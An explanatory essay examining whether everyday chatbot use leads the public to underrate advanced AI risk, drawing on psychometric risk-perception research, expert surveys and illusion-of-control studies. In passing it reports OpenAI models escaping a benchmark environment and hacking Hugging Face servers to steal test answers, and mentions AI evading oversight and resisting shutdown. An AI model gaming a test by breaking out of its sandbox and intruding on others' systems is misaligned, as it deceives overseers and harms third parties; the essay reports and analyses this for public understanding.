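# Why everyday demonstrations of AI shape how the public sees the risks of advanced AI

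## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people associate with human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising pictures. Most people meet it through small jobs, such as when a chatbot drafts an email or suggests a dinner. Novak reported in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (2026) that half of American adults used a chatbot by June 2026. Many of the researchers who build AI fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. One hypothesis about why their warnings sometimes fail to persuade is that people who know AI through small jobs have trouble seeing it as a danger.

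In September 2026, someone who uses AI only for recipes and emails might read an Associated Press story, Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In it, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could seize the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, unless companies spend longer on safeguards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade at 10%. The reader may be unable to connect these warnings with the chatbot that suggests substitutes for buttermilk, and turn the page. Or she may be frightened, because the warnings come from people who build AI. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which judged that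 people outside the companies were increasingly hearing such odds "as a safety alarm".

The claim is that her recipes and emails push her towards turning the page. Spelled out, it is a chain of four links:

1. **What people see.** Most of their encounters with AI are mundane demonstrations: occasions on which they see AI perform an ordinary, low-stakes task, whether a company stages it, the news shows it or they come across it in their own use.
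2. **What they infer about ability.** They conclude that AI in general can do about that much and little more.
3. **How dangerous it feels.** Something with such modest abilities does not seem able to cause a disaster.
4. **Whether they want oversight, and how high they rank it.** Oversight means the rules and institutions through which the public, by way of government, can inspect, limit or stop AI systems. People who feel little danger have little reason to ask for it, or to put it ahead of other things they want.

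Advanced AI risk here means the risk of large-scale harm from AI systems more capable than those the public now uses. It includes catastrophic misuse, such as a group using AI to design a pathogen, and loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown as abilities that could lead to loss of control. Perceived risk is how risky people judge something to be. It can be higher or lower than an expert's estimate of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do.

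AI systems "more capable than those the public now uses" already exist. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Veiga reported that one of the models involved was still in internal testing, so the public had not yet used it.

Any of the four links can fail while the others hold. People may see AI do more than errands, since even someone with no interest in chatbots can read about a break-in. What they see may also be unrepresentative. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best, even though an AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest. Two people can also infer different things from the same blunder. *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that someone who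 uses a chatbot for work forgives the occasional fabrication because the tool is useful overall, while a casual user who encounters one may write off the technology. The essay supports this with a plausible argument but no data.

Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't always go together with supporting oversight. A person can believe everything in Coxon's post and still do nothing, because she thinks nothing can be done or has more urgent worries, such as paying rent. She can also want strict rules for reasons that have little to do with advanced AI. Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction became part of the public discussion.

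A chain like this also tends to weaken an effect at each step. Suppose one mundane demonstration lowers people's estimate of AI's ability by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Suppose too that a drop of one standard deviation in estimated ability lowers perceived risk by 0.3, and that a drop of one in perceived risk lowers support for oversight by 0.3. The demonstration then lowers support for oversight by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. The 0.3 figures are invented, but each would be a respectable finding by itself, and an experiment would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect their product reliably. A demonstration might also lower perceived risk directly, without changing anyone's view of what AI can do, because a handy tool may feel safe. In that case the total effect could be larger than the chain alone would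 produce.

### Underrating ability and underrating danger

People who dismiss the risks of advanced AI may be underestimating what AI can do (a capability discount), or they may accept that it is capable but judge it less dangerous than the evidence warrants (a hazard discount).

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman describes the capability discount. He writes that many sceptics seem to have opened ChatGPT in 2023, asked for a limerick, "watched it fumble, and closed the tab". He has no survey to show how many did this. Anyone who still judges AI by that limerick is making a mistake that can be checked, because AI has since won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and outscored 94% of the expert virologists in a test on laboratory protocols that Bregman cites.

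The Hugging Face break-in is a good case of the hazard discount because so many people commented on it. OpenAI's models were taking a benchmark, a standard test of ability, when they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They exploited a software flaw that the defenders did not know about. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects replies that its columnist received on the social network Bluesky after posting about OpenAI's models. "It's not sentient," one user wrote. "It was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi." The user denies that there is a mind behind the break-in but does not dispute what the models did. The columnist answers that a company with an intruder in its servers will not much care whether the intruder is sentient, which seems right.

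Other dismissals are harder to classify. "Spicy autocomplete" and "advanced text prediction" describe a mechanism, and people who use these phrases usually mean that the mechanism cannot amount to much. That would be a capability discount, but people who make it may still worry about AI. An article in The Wire Science calls the chatbot a "fancier version of the autocomplete feature" on a phone, then warns that such systems are going to kill people, because people will put them in positions they are "far too stupid to have", such as running a suicide prevention hotline. The danger here comes from low ability, so a clumsy everyday demonstration ought to raise concern in a reader persuaded by the article.

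Another reply called the break-in "basically a marketing pitch", which is mainly a judgment about whether the sources can be trusted. The person suspects that companies exaggerate, and that suspicion has some basis. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, many people read his post as fear marketing ahead of a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. In the Hugging Face case the suspicion looks weak. The Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days and that law enforcement became involved. Either way, distrust of companies is a rival explanation for why people dismiss the risks, and it doesn't involve everyday uses of AI such as recipes and emails. The quoted replies illustrate the forms that dismissal takes, but they can't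 show how common each form is, because the columnist picked them from responses to his own post.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence, because a finding about one discount may not apply to the other. If the limerick sceptic watches a current model find a flaw in a company's software, she should think it more able, but she may not worry more, since she can still see it as just a powerful tool. Conversely, news of a chatbot giving deadly medical advice could make AI seem both more dangerous and less able. Researchers have not always measured both perceptions. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) observes that much research on how people perceive AI's risks assumes the tools work, which leaves open whether the people in those studies thought so.

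### Why experts disagree about the danger

A capability discount is fairly easy to establish, because one can test what a system does. A hazard discount is harder to establish, because it depends on what "the evidence warrants", and experts disagree widely about that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, puts it at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

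Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's figure of 25%, which Axios also reported, is for things going "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction, but only within the next decade. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

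The form of the question matters as much. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the main concern. People answer an open question with what is most on their minds, so a researcher who writes "misinformation" may still think a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance.

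Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief about what kind of thing AI will be. Those who see it as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on this statement and academics 2.93. Yet 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so even many people who see AI as a tool do not dismiss the subject.

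Field's explanation is partly that people are unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that advanced systems with different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, but this could be because worried people seek out the literature. The sample is also weak, since about one in ten of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

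Another key question is whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. There is no past case to settle the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, called the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous". It found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible.

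A member of the public who thinks the danger is low is therefore not necessarily mistaken, but she isn't siding with a settled expert view either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Researchers can test the claim without first deciding who is right, by comparing people who have just seen a mundane demonstration with similar people who have not. Watching an AI suggest a buttermilk substitute gives people almost no information about whether a far more capable system would stay under control. If it lowers the risk they perceive from such systems, their inference is faulty, whether the true probability of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

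### What would count against the claim

The strongest evidence against the claim would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot and finds that everyday use doesn't change their level of concern. Researchers have now run experiments with this design. Random assignment matters because worried people may avoid AI in the first place. A survey finding that users are calmer than non-users would fit that explanation as well as it fits the claim.

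High concern among heavy users would also count against the claim. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that chatbot use in the United States rose from 33% of adults in the summer of 2024 to half in 2026, yet only 16% of adults told Pew that AI would have a positive impact on society, and 64% in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast. These figures are only limited evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people less worried. Half of adults do not use chatbots, so the users and the pessimists may partly be different people, and someone who is pessimistic about jobs may never have thought about loss of control.

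A fair test also needs people who use AI a great deal, but only for everyday tasks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate beyond anyone's power to understand or control the systems. Probably few people use AI more than these employees do, but they see it do much more than write emails. Their concern is therefore what one would expect if the kind of exposure matters rather than the amount.

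Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 744 American adults to read newspaper excerpts about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships, and 747 others to read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances much less, with the widest gap for relationships and the narrowest for medicine. In linguistics, where one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to talk, fear was the largest factor behind the lower trust. An ordinary article about a chatbot evidently does not put everyone at ease. But because the comparison was with an article about babies, the experiment cannot show whether people who read about ChatGPT became more or less worried than they had been before. Trust in a new product is also quite different from a judgment about catastrophe.

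## How perceived risk is measured, and where everyday and advanced AI fall

In the 1970s psychologists began to ask why some things feel more dangerous than their death tolls suggest. Car crashes killed far more people than nuclear reactors did, yet reactors often felt less safe. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues proposed that people weigh many things besides the number of deaths, and set out to measure them. Hundreds of later studies, on subjects from bird flu to genetically modified food, have drawn on their approach, called the psychometric method. It is the obvious tool for studying the third link in the chain, where what people think AI can do shapes how dangerous or safe it feels.

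### From thirty hazards to two factors

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with few changes. The original participants were 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and the new ones were 83 Americans who took part online in 2013. Both groups judged the same 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power.

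Some participants first considered the risk of dying from each of the 30 items. They ranked the items by that risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got a 20. In 2013, handguns averaged 77, nuclear power 64, motor vehicles 50 and food colouring 17. Other participants did the same for benefits and were told to ignore the risks. All participants then decided whether each item was acceptably safe and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

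In the last part, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far a person can avoid death or serious injury by skill or care
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
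- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at the level of a gut reaction
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

This took about 90 minutes, and the instructions conceded that the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

The researchers then average each rating over all participants, which leaves a table of 30 rows and nine columns. Many columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people consider voluntary, for instance, also tend to strike them as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few underlying quantities that could account for such patterns. With two factors, the average rating of hazard *i* on scale *j*, after standardising, is

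rating(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*j*) × *F*₁(*i*) + *b*(*j*) × *F*₂(*i*) + error.

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the hazard's positions on the two factors, and the loadings *a* and *b* measure how strongly a scale reflects each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, two scales *j* and *k* should correlate at *a*(*j*)*a*(*k*) + *b*(*j*)*b*(*k*). For example, if the dread scale loads 0.9 on the first factor, the fatality scale loads 0.8, and neither loads on the second, their correlation should be 0.72. Nine scales make 36 pairs, and the analysis picks the loadings that best fit all 36 correlations. Each hazard's two positions can serve as coordinates on a map.

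After the analysis, researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load on it. In 1978, the dread factor covered risks that seem catastrophic, certain to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. The unknown factor covered risks that are new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood, both by scientists and by the people exposed. In later studies, the dread factor also included lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors in 2013 and almost the same ranking of hazards, but dread had more influence than before, and the scales for control and voluntariness contributed more to the dread factor.

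### What goes with a high rating

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used 95 laypeople's ratings of the 30 hazards to measure how well each characteristic predicts perceived risk. A correlation of 1 would mean that a characteristic and perceived risk rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Perceived risk correlated 0.71 with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, 0.68 with dread and 0.30 with the potential for catastrophe. The correlations for delay, familiarity and knowledge were weaker, with none above 0.24. Control, on its own, had a correlation of only −0.07.

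The riskier a hazard seemed, the more people wanted someone to reduce the risk (0.81). When people rated a larger set of hazards on 18 characteristics, the dread factor was also the best predictor of attitudes towards regulation. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict rules. If AI follows the pattern, support for oversight will depend more on whether people can picture a catastrophe than on whether they find AI strange.

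But dread is different from perceived risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed a classic set of these data and found that perceived risk rose with the number of deaths people expected, while dread did not. People may therefore dread AI without expecting it to kill many people, so polling them on how frightened they are will not show what they expect to happen.

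Experts used the word "risk" more narrowly. Their ratings followed technical estimates of annual deaths, so they ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th, whereas the League members ranked nuclear power first. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their ratings of "risk" also reflected other concerns, such as the threat to future generations. Experts can't rely on annual deaths to rate a risk that has no record of them, such as loss of control over AI.

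### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few or no later cancer deaths. It still led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors around the world and much higher construction costs. Slovic and colleagues explain this by the accident's signal value, which is how strongly people see an accident as a sign of more trouble to come. Three Mile Island suggested that nobody understood reactors well enough to control them.

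To test the idea, they described ten imaginary accidents to 21 women. Five had familiar causes. For example, a bus skids on ice and 27 people die, or two jumbo jets collide on a runway and 600 die. The other five suggested that something had gone wrong with a safety system, or that similar mishaps might follow. In one, the steering of a new car model fails and three people die. In another, a reactor core partly melts and one person dies.

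The women's ratings of grief and suffering rose with the number of deaths. The number of deaths made no difference to their ratings of how worried they would be, how many people should hear about the accident and how much effort should go into preventing another one. Those ratings rose with the accident's signal value. People learn nothing new about buses from the skid, but the faulty steering could be in every car of that model.

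In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. These ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. They also correlated 0.94 with how serious the students thought the accident was, which is high enough that the students may have treated the two questions as almost the same. Both samples were small, and all the accidents were hypothetical.

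Newness and poor understanding hardly predict how risky people rate a hazard, but they strongly predict how people react when something goes wrong. A public that knows AI through recipes could therefore be fairly calm about it and then become alarmed very quickly. OpenAI's models killed nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. On this account, the break-in should alarm people more if they see it as evidence that nobody fully understands such systems than if they see it as one more hack, similar to the skidding bus.

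### The trouble with averages

All the correlations with perceived risk so far compare hazards, using ratings averaged over many people. The claim about everyday AI is about why one person worries about AI when another does not. To check whether their method could explain such differences between people, Slovic and colleagues tested, for each of the 30 hazards, whether the people who dreaded it more also rated it riskier. Most of these correlations were weaker than the ones across hazards.

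| What people rated | Comparing 30 hazards | Comparing people, average over hazards | Comparing people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Control | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Wish for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Squaring the correlation between two ratings gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. For dread, a correlation of 0.68 corresponds to 46% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.19 to less than 4%.

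To see how averaging can do this, suppose each rating is the sum of a hazard's reputation, on which everyone agrees, and personal noise with four times the variance. Suppose also that the noise in a person's dread rating is unrelated to the noise in her risk rating. Across all individual ratings of all the hazards, dread and risk then correlate at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the researchers first average over 100 people, the variance of the noise falls from 4 to 0.04 and the correlation rises to 1/1.04, or 0.96. Dread now seems to explain 92% of the variance in perceived risk instead of 4%, although individual ratings are no easier to predict.

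Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics became a persistent critic of the method. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he called it an incomplete account of why people accept some risks and reject others, partly because it left out the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. An earlier paper, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, offered an alternative based on attitude to the technology, sensitivity to risks in general and the specific risk involved. Together, these factors explained well over 60% of the variation in how risky a representative sample of Swedes thought nuclear waste was. He concluded that perceived risk follows from attitude.

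That share is much larger, but part of it may not explain anything. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will probably say that its waste is dangerous, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which opinion produced the other. But if Sjöberg is right that the dislike comes first, a person who resents AI because of her power bill may rate a rogue AI as more dangerous for that reason alone.

Defenders of the method reply that the critics changed two things at once. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) accepts that averaging inflates the correlations, but points out that most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. This makes it unclear why the method then explained less. In the invented example, nuclear power has the same reputation for everybody, so looking at nuclear power alone leaves only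 noise, and the correlation drops to zero. This doesn't mean that dread has no bearing on why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles.

Slovic and colleagues had given further reasons to expect low correlations among individuals. People make careless mistakes, some avoid the ends of a scale, and when everyone agrees, there is no variation to correlate. Slovic and colleagues cite a survey by Gardner and colleagues that sought people who disagreed about nuclear power. Its 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the usual relationships appeared among them. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise found that the typical factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought.

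On balance, the criticism holds for weak claims about individuals but not for the map of hazards. For AI, the nuclear power column is probably the best guide, because people disagree about AI at least as much as they disagree about whether reactors could cause a catastrophe. For nuclear power, the catastrophic potential scale predicted individual judgments (0.32) about as well as it predicted differences among hazards (0.30).

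The map may change with who rates the hazards and which hazards they rate. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, pointed out that the early studies seemed to treat dread or newness as a property of the hazard, although different people may see the same hazard differently. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed how Americans rated four subjects (COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each) on nine characteristics. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality went together for all four subjects, as did the two ratings of how little the public and scientists know. For two of the four, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

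So control was not central to either factor in 1978, later became part of the dread factor, and was sometimes separate from it in the 2026 study. A person may dread a disease but still feel able to avoid it. In research on AI, it therefore makes sense to measure control separately from dread, especially since feeling in control may be one reason people worry so little about a tool they use.

### Seventy-one things that AI might do

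Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied part of the method to AI in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI. The survey used 71 short statements about what AI might do or be like within ten years, some ordinary ("promotes innovation") and some speculative ("considers humans as a threat"). Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out because they tracked the personal risk ratings so closely.

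On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the risk at +35 on average and the experts rated it at +19. The public considered the developments slightly useless on average (−5), while the experts considered them somewhat useful (+15). The experts also thought the developments were more likely to happen than the public did.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and usefulness each contribute to the overall verdict. For the public, each extra point of risk lowered the verdict by 0.36 points, and each extra point of usefulness raised it by 0.70. For the experts, the figures were 0.20 and 0.62. If an AI application became ten points riskier, about five more points of usefulness would offset the change for the public, and about three would for the experts. Both groups gave usefulness more weight than risk, which is one way a handy tool could win approval without anyone having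 judged it safe.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) examined the same German public's views on 71 statements about AI. Respondents rated "AI is humorous" the least risky, at −23, followed by making valuable art and keeping elderly people company. They rated misuse by criminals (+68), surveillance of private life (+67) and deciding the course of wars (+66) the riskiest. An everyday use, "supports me as a helper in my tasks", was among the three statements they liked best overall.

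The same public therefore rated a joking AI and a criminal's AI about 90 points apart on a 200-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that people who know AI as a toy can no longer imagine it as a threat. However, the statements described the threats, so respondents didn't have to imagine them. Someone who rates "is misused by criminals" as very risky may never think of criminals when she hears "AI" on the news. The three most feared developments also all involve people using AI against other people, so their ratings provide little evidence about fear of an AI that nobody controls.

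The public thought it much more likely than experts did that AI would escape human control, and that it would destroy humanity. If ordinary people generally discounted hazards, we would expect them to think these outcomes less likely than experts do.

However, the experts' judgments are a poor measure of the actual risks. The researchers recruited the experts largely through their own contacts, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, not as experts. Sjöberg's *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* also reports that experts generally see risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. This may be true of academics who build AI, though it evidently was not true of the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

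The survey also offers a rough check on the second and third links. People who considered the developments more likely also tended to consider them riskier, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. The check is rough because expecting AI to do something is slightly different from believing it has the ability, and a correlation cannot establish a cause. Still, the weak relationship suggests that correcting a capability discount may not alarm people very much.

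Brauner and colleagues also drew maps, plotting risk against usefulness. Most statements were rated as risky, and those rated riskier tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.52). Together, risk and usefulness explain 96.5% of the differences in the overall verdict among statements, but 82% among members of the public, as one would again expect from averaging. Even 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because asking whether something is useful is nearly the same as asking whether it is positive. The researchers did not ask about dread, newness or control, so their maps cannot be used to place AI alongside nuclear power or bicycles.

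### A shopping list and an unchecked researcher

The original nine scales can do that, at least in principle. The ratings below are for two uses of AI, "AI writes my shopping list" and "AI conducts research that no human can check". They illustrate how a moderately worried person might answer and do not come from a survey.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Writes my shopping list | Conducts research that no human can check |
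|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 1 | 6 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 2 | 5 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to those exposed | 2 | 6 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to science | 2 | 6 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 6 | 2 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3 | 1 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 1 | 6 |
| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 1 | 5 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 1 | 5 |

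A simple average can stand in for the factor scores. For dread, the last three rows average 1.0 for the shopping list and 5.3 for the research. For the unknown factor, the rows for delay, the two kinds of knowledge, and newness (reversed so that 7 means new) average 2.8 for the shopping list and 6.0 for the research. The shopping list is therefore near home appliances, as something people understand and do not dread. The unchecked research falls in the corner where Slovic and colleagues' participants put reactor accidents and DNA technology.

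The worst outcome of a bad shopping list is a second trip to the shop. The user notices the mistake herself and can stop using the tool. A flaw in research that nobody can check may stay hidden for years and could affect people who never agreed to the research. The two uses are most alike in newness, because both are recent.

The ratings in the second column depend heavily on who gives them. Someone who sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off might give the research a 6 for control and a 2 for both catastrophe and dread. Its dread average would then fall from 5.3 to 3.0, about halfway to the shopping list's average, while its unknown average would stay at 6.0. That person could answer this way without confusing the research with a shopping list. Someone who thinks AI could never do such research might give exactly the ratings in the second column and still not worry, because none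 of the nine scales covers whether AI will ever be able to do it. To detect a capability discount, researchers have to add a question about likelihood, as Brauner and colleagues did.

X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to radiation, but X-rays are routine and useful. The League of Women Voters group ranked nuclear power first for risk and X-rays 22nd, and in 2013 the average scores were 64 and 20. Familiarity with X-rays evidently did not make nuclear power feel safe. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because few patients think of an X-ray as an example of nuclear technology, whereas the shopping list and the research are both called AI.

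A shared name or purpose can affect how alike people judge two things to be. Slovic and colleagues mention a study by Hutchinson in which people judged nuclear power and other electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both produce power, although the League group ranked nuclear power first for risk and other electric power 18th. They also report Johnson and Tversky's suggestion that people use such similarities to decide what new evidence applies to. After someone poisoned packets of Tylenol, a painkiller, people seemed to grow afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of food, which would have been just as easy to poison.

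If people group AI in the same way, they may apply what they learn from a shopping list to everything else called AI, even though they would rate the two uses very differently side by side. A survey that describes each use will then show the 90-point gap in the German data, while a question about "AI" will measure opinions of whatever use each respondent has in mind.

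## Why a tool that seems under the user's control feels safe

People choose to have AI write a shopping list and can stop whenever they like, but most would have no say in research that a company's AI conducts. If risks feel smaller when people choose and control them, people who know AI only as a tool they start and stop themselves may also feel safe about systems over which they would have no such control.

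### A thousand times more risk

The best-known estimate of how much voluntariness affects the risks people accept comes from the engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969 he argued that accident records reveal which risks a society accepts. He plotted the risk of death from several activities against the benefit per person, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary ones. The voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher, so he suggested that the public would accept voluntary risks that much greater than involuntary ones.

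Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran Starr's analysis and found that the number was not robust. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no obvious benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best-fitting line had involuntary risk rising with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. On those lines, doubling the benefit divides the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by 2^(6 − 1.8), or about 18, and the lines eventually cross, so no single multiple can describe the pattern. The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

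A more basic problem is that accident records show how many people died, but not how risky they thought the activity was or whether they had an alternative, such as a bus they could have taken instead of driving to work. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk were important to whether people accept it. Later rating studies give this idea only weak support, since control on its own barely correlated with perceived risk. Starr's figure is therefore best treated as an early suggestion that voluntariness matters, not a measure of how much.

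### Lottery tickets and a useless dial

People can also feel in control when they are not. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that games of chance would produce it if they shared features with games of skill, such as choice, familiarity and active involvement.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of Langer's lottery experiments. In one, office workers paid $1 for a ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven picked their own ticket, and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. When Langer offered to buy the tickets back before the draw, those who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In the other experiment, some people learned their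 three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap their tickets for tickets in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over successive days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned them all at once.

People may have other reasons for keeping a lottery ticket. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to swap tickets, and fewer than half agreed, although more than 90% agreed to the same offer for pens. Their controls ruled out inflated hopes of winning as the explanation. The students were reluctant because they would regret the swap if the old ticket won.

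Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people who chose three numbers from one to six rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who received random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In the few experiments where choice seemed to matter, some participants had already believed that one option was luckier and picked it for that reason. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little by itself, but see it as one of many factors that can contribute to a belief in control. The 17 experiments do not show whether involvement over several days has an effect, which would be a closer parallel to using a chatbot every day.

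Clark and Wohl mention an experiment that is closer to the claim about AI than the lottery studies are, because it involves fear rather than hope of winning. Patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Some were given a dial and told it could reduce the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, yet these patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious. A sense of control can evidently calm people without making them safer, at least when the threat is immediate and physical.

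A chatbot user's control is mostly real. If the chatbot gives her a bad recipe, she can ignore it and nothing will happen. She is mistaken only if she expects the same control over other kinds of AI.

### What remains outside the chat window

A chatbot user has at least four forms of control. She starts the conversation, reads the answer before anything happens, and can ignore it or close the window. The table shows how much of each would remain if the system worked differently.

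| What the user can do | If it acts for days | If it runs in many copies | If someone else operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start it | Yes, but one decision covers many steps | Yes, unless copies start further copies | No |
| Read the answer first | Only if it pauses for approval | Only a small sample | Only if the operator shows her |
| Ignore the answer | Not once it has acted | Not once any copy has acted | Not if the action affects her |
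| Stop it | Yes, if she notices a problem in time | Only by stopping every copy | No |

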